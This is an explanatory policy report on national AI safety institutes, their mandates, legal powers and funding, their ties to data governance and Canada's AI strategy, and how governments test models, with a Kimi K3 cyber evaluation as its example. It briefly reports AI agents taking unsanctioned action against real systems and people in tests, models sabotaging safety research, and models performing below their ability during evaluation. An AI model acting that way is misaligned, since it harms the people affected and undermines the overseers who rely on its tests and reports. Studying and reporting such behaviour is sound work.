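# National AI safety infrastructure and its relation to data governance

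## What "AI safety infrastructure" and "data governance" mean in a national policy

AI safety infrastructure is the set of public institutions, testing capacity, monitoring and response arrangements that a country uses to find and reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Its best-known part is the AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body that evaluates AI models and studies their risks. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, India and Australia have each set up or announced one, and none has a general law that binds AI companies across the economy. Their governments can test a model and publish the result, but the power to make a company change something usually comes from another law, very often the law on personal data. A policy on AI safety therefore soon has to deal with data governance, the rules and institutions that decide how organisations collect, describe,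 share, use, protect and delete data.

### Safety infrastructure and AI infrastructure

"AI safety infrastructure" has no settled legal definition and is easily confused with "AI infrastructure", which nearly always refers to hardware. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026), a briefing note for India's February 2026 AI summit, divides AI infrastructure into a physical layer of data centres, chips and the energy they use, and a digital layer of data, models and applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the physical layer by counting state-backed supercomputing clusters, which rose from 3 to 44 in Europe and Central Asia between 2018 and 2025. A country can have plenty of this hardware and still have no one able to assess whether a given model is safe to use in a hospital.

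Official documents blur the distinction between safety infrastructure and computing infrastructure. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) puts testing, certification and standards under the heading "Ensure Canadian AI Infrastructure is Safe and Trustworthy", then some fifteen pages later uses "infrastructure" for supercomputers, cloud services and fibre lines. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) lists 38,000 graphics processors under "infrastructure" alongside a recommendation to secure datasets and computing power for safety testing. The two overlap because safety tests run on chips, but testing is an activity that uses the hardware as a resource.

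AI safety infrastructure is clearer when defined by function. A country has it to the extent that someone measures what models do, monitors systems in use, sets the standards for judging them, and reports findings to someone who can act on them.

Measuring means evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Red-teaming is evaluation in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Tests before release miss some problems, so somebody also has to collect reports of AI incidents (events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm) and of near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Standards define requirements such as "robust" precisely enough for a tester to check whether a system meets them.

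To act on a finding, an evaluation body needs enforcement power, meaning legal authority to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Governments often don't provide this power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed laws, guidance and strategies and found that almost every evaluation body lacked power to act on its findings. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks required anyone to send the result to a named authority. The study codes only what documents require, so an institute with informal influence on a minister would still appear powerless.

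People also disagree about what "safety" covers. Sengupta describes one camp that uses the word for unlikely but catastrophic events, such as humans losing control of a very capable system. Another camp, strong among civil society groups and governments in the Global South, uses it for existing harms such as discrimination, misinformation and privacy violations. The choice of definition affects what an institute tests and whom it hires, but the four functions stay the same. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which Sengupta read as a turn towards narrower security priorities.

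### The models and the companies that train them

Much of the testing concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into many products. CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' vital signs and warns staff when they are likely to get worse, is not general-purpose because it does only one job. The distinction matters to regulators because a general-purpose model acquires its abilities, including dangerous ones, in training, and every product that uses the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues point out that inspecting a single application will not reveal these abilities.

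A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, as a stand-in for capability, but they have set different thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", while California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, reserves the term "frontier model" for those above 10²⁶. By published estimates, the Toronto company Cohere falls below California's threshold, so Schwab and colleagues count Canada among the countries with no frontier developer. The Canadian government, however, describes the country as home to one of a "handful of frontier model companies". Under the stricter definition, Canada has to govern models trained by foreign companies that it can neither license nor tax.

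### Canada's "AI for All" as a specimen

Canada is a useful example because its government has put most of the pieces into one document without having a general AI law. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy on 4 June 2026 and promised new legislation, investments and programs over five years (*Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). Most of the strategy's 50 pages concern skills, computing power and growth. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent. It treats safety as a condition of reaching that target because ministers reason that people will not adopt what they distrust, and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a survey the strategy cites.

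The safety measures sort by function as follows.

| Measure | Money or bill behind it | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Measuring models; some watching, through a brief to track emerging risks |
| Monitoring and reporting of AI incidents | None | Watching systems in use |
| Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content | No sum given | Watching, by making AI output traceable |
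| Canada Trusted AI Certification | No sum given | Setting standards and checking products |
| Standards Council of Canada's AI program | Renewed funding, no sum given | Setting standards |
| Work with frontier companies on cyber and security threats | No sum given | Passing on findings, by cooperation |
| New consumer privacy law | Bill C-36 | Acting, by legal compulsion |
| New online safety law | Separate bill, June 2026 | Acting, by legal compulsion |

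The institute's C$50 million is much less than the C$700 million the government promised for subsidised computing for smaller firms, and the same as the amount for a program that helps artists use AI. The strategy gives no period for spending the institute's money.

Incident monitoring is the weakest entry. The strategy mentions it in the introduction to its section, as one way of giving people "clear signals of safety and accountability", but not in any of the six key actions that follow. It has no responsible agency or budget line. A witness told a House of Commons of Canada committee in 2026 that governments have "little to no visibility" into AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The witness also wanted an immediate moratorium on the latest agents and was hardly neutral, but the closest the strategy comes to addressing the complaint is asking the institute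 to track risks.

Nearly all the binding requirements are in the two new laws, since the strategy does not require companies to seek a certificate. Ministers moved quickly on both. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that the strategy, a bill requiring social media platforms to ban children under 16, and the privacy bill all came in the last two weeks of the parliamentary sitting. The Government of Canada (2026) called the privacy bill a "cornerstone" of the strategy. But no key action in the safety chapter names a regulator who must respond when the institute finds a fault. In *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reported a broader concern among experts, who could not tell who in government is responsible for delivering the plan.

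### Data governance is wider than privacy law

Privacy law, also called data protection law, governs the handling of personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. A privacy regulator is the public authority that enforces it. Data governance includes privacy law and its enforcement but is much broader. Digital Policy Alert, in *Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36) including data protection regulation* (2026), classes the Canadian bill's privacy rules as one instrument within the policy area "data governance", and a second Digital Policy Alert entry (2026) classes its rules on sending data abroad as another. The Senate of Canada made a similar distinction in October 2025 when it ordered a study of AI, listing "data governance and sovereignty" separately from "ethics, privacy and safety".

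Part of data governance concerns where data may be kept. Data localisation measures require organisations to keep or process data inside the country. Stanford HAI counted 77 such measures adopted by governments in East Asia and the Pacific through 2024, compared with 3 in North America. Another part concerns connecting data held in separate systems. Canada's strategy calls data a "strategic national asset" and sets aside C$100 million for a Health Sector Data Space, which would link standardised health datasets, and another C$100 million to extend a hospital data platform to five more provinces. A country with a strict privacy law could still govern its data badly if, for example, its hospitals recorded the same blood test in ten formats and nobody had the authority to choose one.

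Data governance affects AI safety first by restraining AI systems. A privacy statute applies to anyone who handles personal data, whatever tool they use, so it can cover a company that trains a model on customer records even if the statute never mentions AI. It can also cover automated decisions, which a computer system makes about a person wholly or largely by itself, such as refusing a loan. India relies on this coverage. Its guidelines list the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 among the existing laws that cover AI, though they also say the government still has to clarify how data protection principles apply to AI development. In Canada, the privacy commissioner was already enforcing the older statute when the strategy appeared, and DLA Piper noted that complaints under it had risen 109 percent in a year.

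The other connection is that safety bodies need data for their own work, and the same rules apply to them. After St. Michael's switched on CHARTWatch, unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent, according to a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. To test whether the system would do as well in Winnipeg, an outside tester would need the records of patients there. Incident databases raise the same difficulty, since a useful report of a chatbot harming someone may include the conversation. India's guidelines call for both evaluation datasets for safety testing and a national incident database, while its privacy act relies on consent.

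These two roles can conflict. A strict rule against reusing personal data gives a regulator considerable power over an AI company, but it may also keep a public tester from seeing the records that would show what the company's system does, unless the legislature writes an exception.

### Countries with and without a comprehensive AI law

A comprehensive AI law is a statute that places binding duties on AI developers or users across all sectors. It differs from soft law, which is guidance, codes and standards that create no legally enforceable duty of their own, and from binding rules that apply to only one industry or one kind of harm. Australia has a binding online safety standard that covers some AI services, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, but neither covers AI across a national economy. Soft law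 is far more common than binding law; only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected are in binding law.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the standard example of a comprehensive law. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect that August. Providers whose models carry systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice describes how to meet these duties, but it is soft law and binds only the companies that sign it. South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, with an enforcement decree of 2026, requires "AI business operators", which include developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, to assess and manage risk. Schwab and colleagues found binding, economy-wide duties of this kind on providers only in the EU and South Korea. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and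 Nigeria would add more, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. The Korean act is narrower than the European one because, of the jurisdictions studied, only the EU legally obliges developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's lead partly reflects their method, since they based their categories partly on the EU's act.

Japan has an AI statute but usually falls into the other group. Its 2025 act on promoting AI development and use sets out principles and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy but face no penalty if they do not. Schwab and colleagues therefore record Japan as having economy-wide provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, but no hard law on any of the four.

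In a country with a comprehensive law, an official who learns that a model is dangerous can cite a duty the developer already has. Elsewhere, the official must find another statute that covers the harm. Four in five of the public bodies in the twenty-jurisdiction study have mandates older than general-purpose AI, and they mostly impose duties on those they already regulated, such as platforms, banks and public purchasers. Anton Leicht, an analyst whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, thinks countries without frontier developers should accept this and concentrate on how people deploy AI, because the EU has repeatedly delayed its act and would struggle politically to enforce it against American companies. But if a model acquires a dangerous ability during training, rules on deployment apply only after the ability already exists.

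### How Canada's AI act died

Canada tried to join the first group. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the third part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new consumer privacy act and an act to create a privacy tribunal. According to the Parliament of Canada's record of the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the government introduced the bill in June 2022 and members sent it to committee in April 2023. The committee took it up at 34 meetings over the following year and a half, but the bill never left committee. In November 2024 the committee confirmed a pause until at least February, with a long list of amendments still to consider. The parties were divided on several points, including whether to drop the privacy tribunal, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he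 would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued, which ends a session. Fasken's *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025) explained that prorogation terminated every bill that had not received Royal Assent.

AIDA died when Parliament was prorogued, but it was already in trouble after thirty months in the House of Commons without leaving committee. Technology companies complained that it might be stricter than the EU's act. Civil society critics objected to how the government handled the bill; one academic signed OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (2024) only "reluctantly", citing poor consultation with First Nations and a flawed committee process. AIDA was also held up by a dispute over a tribunal for privacy cases, because it was bundled with privacy legislation.

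The government's strategy includes no successor to AIDA, and Bill C-36 revives the privacy reform without an AI part, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes. Federal regulators meanwhile rely on privacy, human rights, consumer, competition and sector laws. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes these laws, along with a voluntary code for generative AI and a directive on automated decisions that binds only federal institutions. There is a respectable case for continuing to rely on existing laws. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Strategy Task Force Final Report* argued that amended online harms and privacy acts could provide most of the safeguards it recommended, and sooner.

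Others doubted it on the day the strategy came out. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, told BetaKit that nobody could judge the governance before seeing the law (*Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens*). The privacy bill followed eleven days later. Helen Hayes, a doctoral researcher at McGill University, complained that the strategy had no independent safety audits. A privacy bill does not settle that, because a company can handle personal data lawfully and still release a model that no outsider has tested.

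## The national AI safety institute: mandate, legal powers, money and staff

A government that sets up an AI safety institute has to decide what the institute may study, which department will run it, whether it needs an act of parliament, and how to pay for staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Ministers have mostly made these decisions by announcement, which let them launch the institutes quickly but also lets later ministers change them just as quickly.

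### What the institute may study

Britain has publicly narrowed its institute's mandate. The institute gained a focus on serious risks with security implications when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, ADS reported in *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). It would also stop working on bias and free speech, according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, described the narrower mandate in a parliamentary answer a year later, writing that the institute exists to deepen understanding of "frontier AI risks" and works with the national security community (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

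A reasonable argument for the narrower mandate is that a university can study biased hiring software but cannot check a model's answers about nerve agents against classified material. The drawback is that there may be no public body testing for everyday harms, which affect far more people.

Canada has kept a broader mandate. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute lists impersonation and fraud among the risks it studies, along with systems that may be dangerous or may hinder human oversight. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in the House, describes ten grants made under the institute's research program in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and aligning models with human values. Two longer projects followed that November. One deals with fake content reaching the courts.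 The other deals with AI models that serve linguistic minorities badly because of dialect bias, which means Canada began funding work on bias nine months after Britain told its institute to stop such work.

Indian specialists want a mandate that fits local conditions. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, said in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that tests of foreign models in India would have to cover regional accents, caste, religion and income differences. Foreign institutes have little reason to build such tests.

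### Host department and legal basis

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, launched the Canadian institute in November 2024 with money from that year's budget, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Parliament passed no act to create it. The other six institutes began in much the same way. The money column in the table below gives launch or expansion sums, which cannot be used to rank the institutes because they cover different periods.

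| Country | Name | Host | How it began | Money announced | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Technology ministry until July 2026; the Cabinet Office now deals with it | Government taskforce, 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce (2023) | None |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | Up to US$10 million (2024) | Tests by agreement with developers |
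| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Minister's announcement, 2024 | C$50 million over five years (2024); C$50 million to expand (2026) | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Ministers' announcement, 2025 | A$29.9 million (2025) | None |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Minister's announcement, 2025 | Unclear | None |
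| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision, 2024 | Unclear | None |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | New role for an existing centre, 2024 | S$50 million for the centre (2022) | None |

The host organisation affects whom the institute answers to. Canada's industry department is responsible for both the institute and a strategy with a chapter on "Scaling Canadian AI Champions". The American host writes technical standards and does not regulate companies, which suits measurement but leaves the institute without an enforcement arm in the same organisation. Singapore put its institute in a university, which is at some distance from ministers but also has no authority over companies.

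A government can also abolish the department that hosts its institute. In July 2026 the British government announced that it would scrap its technology ministry. AI policy and "engagement with the AI Security Institute" would go to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The government's closing notice for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* splits its duties among three departments. "Engagement with" the institute does not clearly mean taking it over, which leaves some doubt about whether its staff moved too. The institute carried on, and in October ministers were still naming it as Canada's partner.

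The US government made similar changes. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" as Britain had. Neither country's changes needed a vote in the legislature, because no statute had fixed either institute's name or duties.

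A government could set up the institute as a testing body by administrative decision now and legislate its powers later. The European Commission created its AI Office this way in January 2024, and the AI Act, passed later that year, gave the Office its enforcement powers. But the legislation might not pass, as Canada's failed AI act showed.

### Canada's reported renaming

The Canadian government still calls its institute the Canadian AI Safety Institute, although Schwab and colleagues state that it has become the "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute". The institute's own site used the older name with a post dated 8 July 2026. On 13 October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which runs the institute, recommitted to cooperation between "the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute" in *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership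 on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

Someone probably gave Canada's institute the new name of the international network it belongs to. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The error does not affect the study's findings about the institute's powers, but readers who search for the new name will not find the Canadian body. They may also confuse it with the American center, which shares its abbreviation, CAISI.

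### What India has

India's IT minister announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The plan was for a hub-and-spoke model, with universities and other research bodies as the spokes. Business Standard wrote on 23 September 2026 that the government had established the institute to work on safety testing, standards and evaluation. Eight days later, the Hindustan Times published a column headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

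Both can be right, because they use the word "institute" differently. The column describes safety institutes as organisations designed to test models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. India has a body with that mandate, but it is much less clear whether any organisation there does the work. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that the country's immediate priority was the ability to test AI systems independently, which suggests that it lacks a working national tester. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) also called for independent checks on AI systems. B. Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the government's own AI guidelines.

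Two other sources support this. Canada's industry department listed the ten members of the international network in its briefing note, and the list included Kenya but not India. Schwab and colleagues group India with Singapore as countries that publish testing methods and leave others to apply them. It is fairest to say that India has a safety institute in government policy, with a mandate but no enforcement powers, and that well-placed people do not yet regard it as an independent testing organisation.

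### Money and people

Canada's first C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year. Of the C$50 million, C$27 million goes to a research stream run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research funder outside the government, according to Academica's *Canada launches AI-focused institute*. CIFAR gives the money to academics who propose their own questions. In the other stream, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government directs. It had started 13 of these by the time of the Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada briefing, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous agents and benchmarks for AI models. The institute's own office in the industry department handles policy and international relations.

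This arrangement let Canada start quickly, since CIFAR, the Council and the country's three national AI research institutes already employed or funded the researchers. It works less well for testing models, because nobody can order an academic on a research grant to examine a new model at short notice. The OECD's policy database puts technical evaluation of advanced models first among the institute's three core activities, ahead of developing test methods and international coordination. Yet a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues in mid-2026 that the National Research Council had only recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. The government intends to spend part of the second C$50 million, announced in June 2026, on "transparent evaluations of AI models".

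Britain hired its own technical team, partly from the companies whose models it would test. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Such people know how frontier developers train and test their models, and a government can seldom train such staff itself. They also have friends, former colleagues and perhaps future employers in the industry.

Countries that cannot hire a full team can borrow staff from another country. Canada and Britain agreed in October 2026 to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A year earlier, Canada had put C$1 million into a joint fund with the British institute to support research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

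Headcounts are a poor way to compare the institutes because people outside an institute may do much of its work. A count of Canada's office would leave out the National Research Council and the CIFAR grant-holders who do most of the research, while a count of Britain's institute would include its testers. A more useful comparison is how many people each government can assign to testing a new model within a week, and whether those people have tested one before.

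### Evaluation bodies in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the best comparative evidence on the institutes' powers. They searched for rules aimed at general-purpose AI and found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Of these provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own in force. The ten include France and Germany, because all their binding rules on general-purpose AI are EU law.

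 France and Germany count among the ten because all their binding rules on general-purpose AI are EU law.

The documents name 144 public bodies with some role in governing these models. Governments created 31 of them for AI. The other 113 are older, mostly ministries and sector regulators, and include 15 data protection authorities. About 48 percent of the bodies have enforcement powers, including nearly six in ten of the older ones but only four of the 31 new ones. Those four are the European AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

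Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models: the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, France, Germany and Switzerland. Only the EU's body, the AI Office, can act on what it finds. It can demand information from a developer, run its own evaluations, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers are backed by fines. The British institute can publish its findings, and in Japan chief AI officers report on government systems to their ministry, but neither route lets the evaluator compel a developer to change its model.

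Schwab and colleagues also found that governments set up testing bodies before they require testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 23 create institutes, toolkits or similar infrastructure without requiring anyone to run a test, and only six of the 136 are in binding law. No government has assigned its institute to monitor for breaches of its bans on AI uses. Governments that name an outside monitor choose an older body, such as a court, a police force or a purchasing ministry.

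Several limits of the study directly affect these results. It is a working paper that invites corrections. It leaves out the United States and China, so it has nothing on the American center. The sample is not random, and the data stop at 30 July 2026. The study counts one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can outweigh a short but powerful statute.

For data governance, the study's most important limit is its restriction to general-purpose AI. It usually leaves out a general privacy law that never mentions such models, even if a privacy regulator could use that law against a chatbot company. The 22 percent therefore measures how much AI-specific governance is binding and is a poor guide to how much binding law an AI company faces. The study also excludes voluntary industry commitments and national security rules. Institutes get much of their access to models through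 voluntary agreements, and the British one works with the security services, so the study misses two ways an institute without legal powers might still have influence. A body with legal powers may also have less influence than those powers suggest. One source that the researchers cite describes the European AI Office, the only evaluator with real powers, as short of resources for its mandate.

### Whether an institute should have enforcement powers

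Supporters of a purely technical institute argue that developers would give it more access to their models than they would give a body that could fine them. Developers do not have to show a foreign government an unreleased model, and the British institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. A company would send its lawyers and hand over as little as possible if it expected a fine, but it has some reason to let testers in early, when it can still fix a fault cheaply, if it expects useful technical advice. The Canadian institute has followed this approach by signing a memorandum of understanding with Cohere.

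The same reasoning applies to candour. In July 2026 the British institute published an account of nineteen events in its own tests in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month. All three organisations had embarrassing things to admit, and if the institute had also been preparing penalties, its lawyers and the companies' lawyers would probably have been less willing to publish details. This is a guess about motives, but aviation and medicine have needed special protections to get candid reports from people who fear punishment, which suggests that the fear is real and that lawmakers can reduce it.

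Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. A minister launched the Canadian institute while Canada's AI bill was still stuck in committee, and the institute was funding research within a year.

A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", which suggests that formal powers may matter less than they seem to. But that pressure comes from ministries that buy from the companies or supervise them. A safety institute has no contracts to withhold and no licences to revoke, so it would have to rely on another part of government to apply the pressure.

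One argument against an institute without legal powers is that companies can refuse to cooperate. Padmanabhuni wants a regulator "with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release, and argues that a body without such authority ends up as a "coordination forum". Padmanabhuni was talking about industry bodies, but the same criticism applies to a public institute whose findings a developer may ignore. Canada's voluntary code on generative AI already has this problem. The Canadian expert in the Schwab study thought it carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

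Voluntary access is also limited. Private testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research examine frontier models before release under similar arrangements, and evaluators report that developers give them inconsistent access and a few days rather than weeks for testing. A government institute may get better terms because it can offer classified expertise, but the developer still decides which model the institute can test and for how long.

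That dependence can lead to capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to check. An institute that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to be lenient with them. Hiring from the industry adds to the risk, as does having a host department that also promotes companies. The Government of Canada names Cohere in its strategy as an example of Canadian strength in AI models and plans to use its own purchasing to help domestic firms grow. The department behind that plan also oversees the institute that works with Cohere on safety. None of this is evidence that anyone has softened a finding. An institute could reduce the suspicion by publishing its terms of access and its negative results. Giving it enforcement powers would not remove the problem, since industries have captured powerful regulators too.

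The institutes' dependence on ministers is better documented. A minister's speech ended the British institute's work on bias and free speech, and the institute then lost its parent ministry in a reorganisation. A minister who can remove a subject can also quietly discourage a report that would embarrass a favoured investor. A statute could protect the institute by fixing its duties, its director's term and its right to publish, without giving it any power to punish companies. The debate often treats independence from ministers and power over developers as a single choice, although they are separate.

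Bills in the US Congress have proposed both voluntary and mandatory cooperation by AI companies. In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young sponsored a bill to give the US institute a basis in statute, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored another to create a similar permanent center. Both bills would have protected the work from a change of president while keeping companies' cooperation voluntary. They lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, weeks before the new administration began remaking the institute. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored a bill that would require developers of advanced models to take part in a government evaluation program before deployment, with fines for refusing. It would put the program in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and leave the Commerce Department's center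 unchanged.

For India, Mangalwedhe would instead make rules binding where organisations use AI for hiring, credit, insurance and public services, and keep rules for the models voluntary, because the country mostly uses models trained abroad. This proposal would change if an Indian laboratory began training at frontier scale. The plan suits regulators who already supervise banks and employers, but it relies on foreign developers to control dangerous abilities in their models voluntarily.

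The arguments for trust and candour are strongest against giving one body both testing and enforcement, but they do not rule out letting another body act on the findings. The European AI Office, for example, holds the power to fine and has contracted METR for technical help with assessing the risk that humans lose control of a model. Schwab and colleagues reach a similar view from their data and treat the lack of consequences for findings as a matter of how governments write an institute's mandate. A country could leave its institute as it is and require a regulator with existing powers to respond to the institute's findings within a fixed time. Some developers would then share less, knowing that a bad result might reach the regulator. Less information would be lost if the law also required developers to submit their most capable models for testing.

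## How a government tests AI models

Most AI safety institutes cannot make a developer do anything, so their influence depends largely on the quality of their tests. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack computer systems. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot filter requests or withdraw it. The institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release.

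### Choosing a harm and a kind of test

Testers begin by writing down what they want to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the international network of institutes, NAAIMES, recommends defining the exact ability before running any tests. "Useful to hackers", for example, is too vague. For Kimi K3, the two institutes tested whether the model could write a program that exploits a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. That definition is specific enough that two testers working independently could agree on whether the model had succeeded.

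Capability tests measure what a model can do when somebody asks it well. Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do when its instructions leave it a choice. AISI has tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech, and whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Safeguard tests check whether a model's refusals and filters hold when people try to get round them. Uplift studies measure a model's effect on users by comparing the results of people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it with only an internet search.

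The same model can look alarming in one kind of test and harmless in another. It might be able to explain how to make a poison, refuse nearly everyone who asks, and add little to what a trained chemist could find in a library. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes disabled the safeguards on the American models used for comparison to measure their maximum ability. Those models' scores therefore don't show what a member of the public could get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

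Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a minister wants to know, but they are expensive because they need volunteers and a comparison group. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions for such studies across the twenty jurisdictions they reviewed, one in the EU's code of practice and the other in AISI's 2024 description of its methods. International agreement on method is furthest along for automated capability tests, which are the easiest to run. The network's guide concentrates on these and leaves out uplift studies, behaviour tests and red-teaming.

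### Getting access to the model

The institutes could test Kimi K3 because it was already public, although Moonshot's hosting limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. To test an unreleased model, an institute needs the developer's consent. In May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. In October AISI referred to the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", so the center has apparently changed its name.

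Other agreements promise less, such as the memorandum of understanding that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute but does not mention handing over a model, and it states that the parties do not intend it to have legal effect. Anthropic promised more in its press announcement, including joint safety and security evaluations, and compared the arrangement to the early access it gives institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. Australia would have no right to enforce the arrangement if the company changed its mind.

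Britain has already had trouble with voluntary access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but notes that AISI relies on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. CAISI is in a stronger position because the US government can put pressure on companies based in the US.

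A developer that agrees to a test still decides how much the testers can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, testers can inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it, which can reveal abilities that its safety training had hidden. Testers also need to know how the developer trained and tested the model, and they need enough time to test it themselves. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

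Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or details of how to defeat a safeguard, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these problems as other industries do, with non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire and records of everything a tester opens. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which drew on work with 39 experts, matches each type of access with the risks it creates, so that developers and testers can negotiate specific permissions.

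Depth of access matters most when a test finds nothing. Black-box access, which lets testers see only a model's answers, is enough to show that the model can produce a working attack if it does so during the test. If it produces none, testers with only this access may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the ability, refused, or performed below its ability.

### Building the tasks

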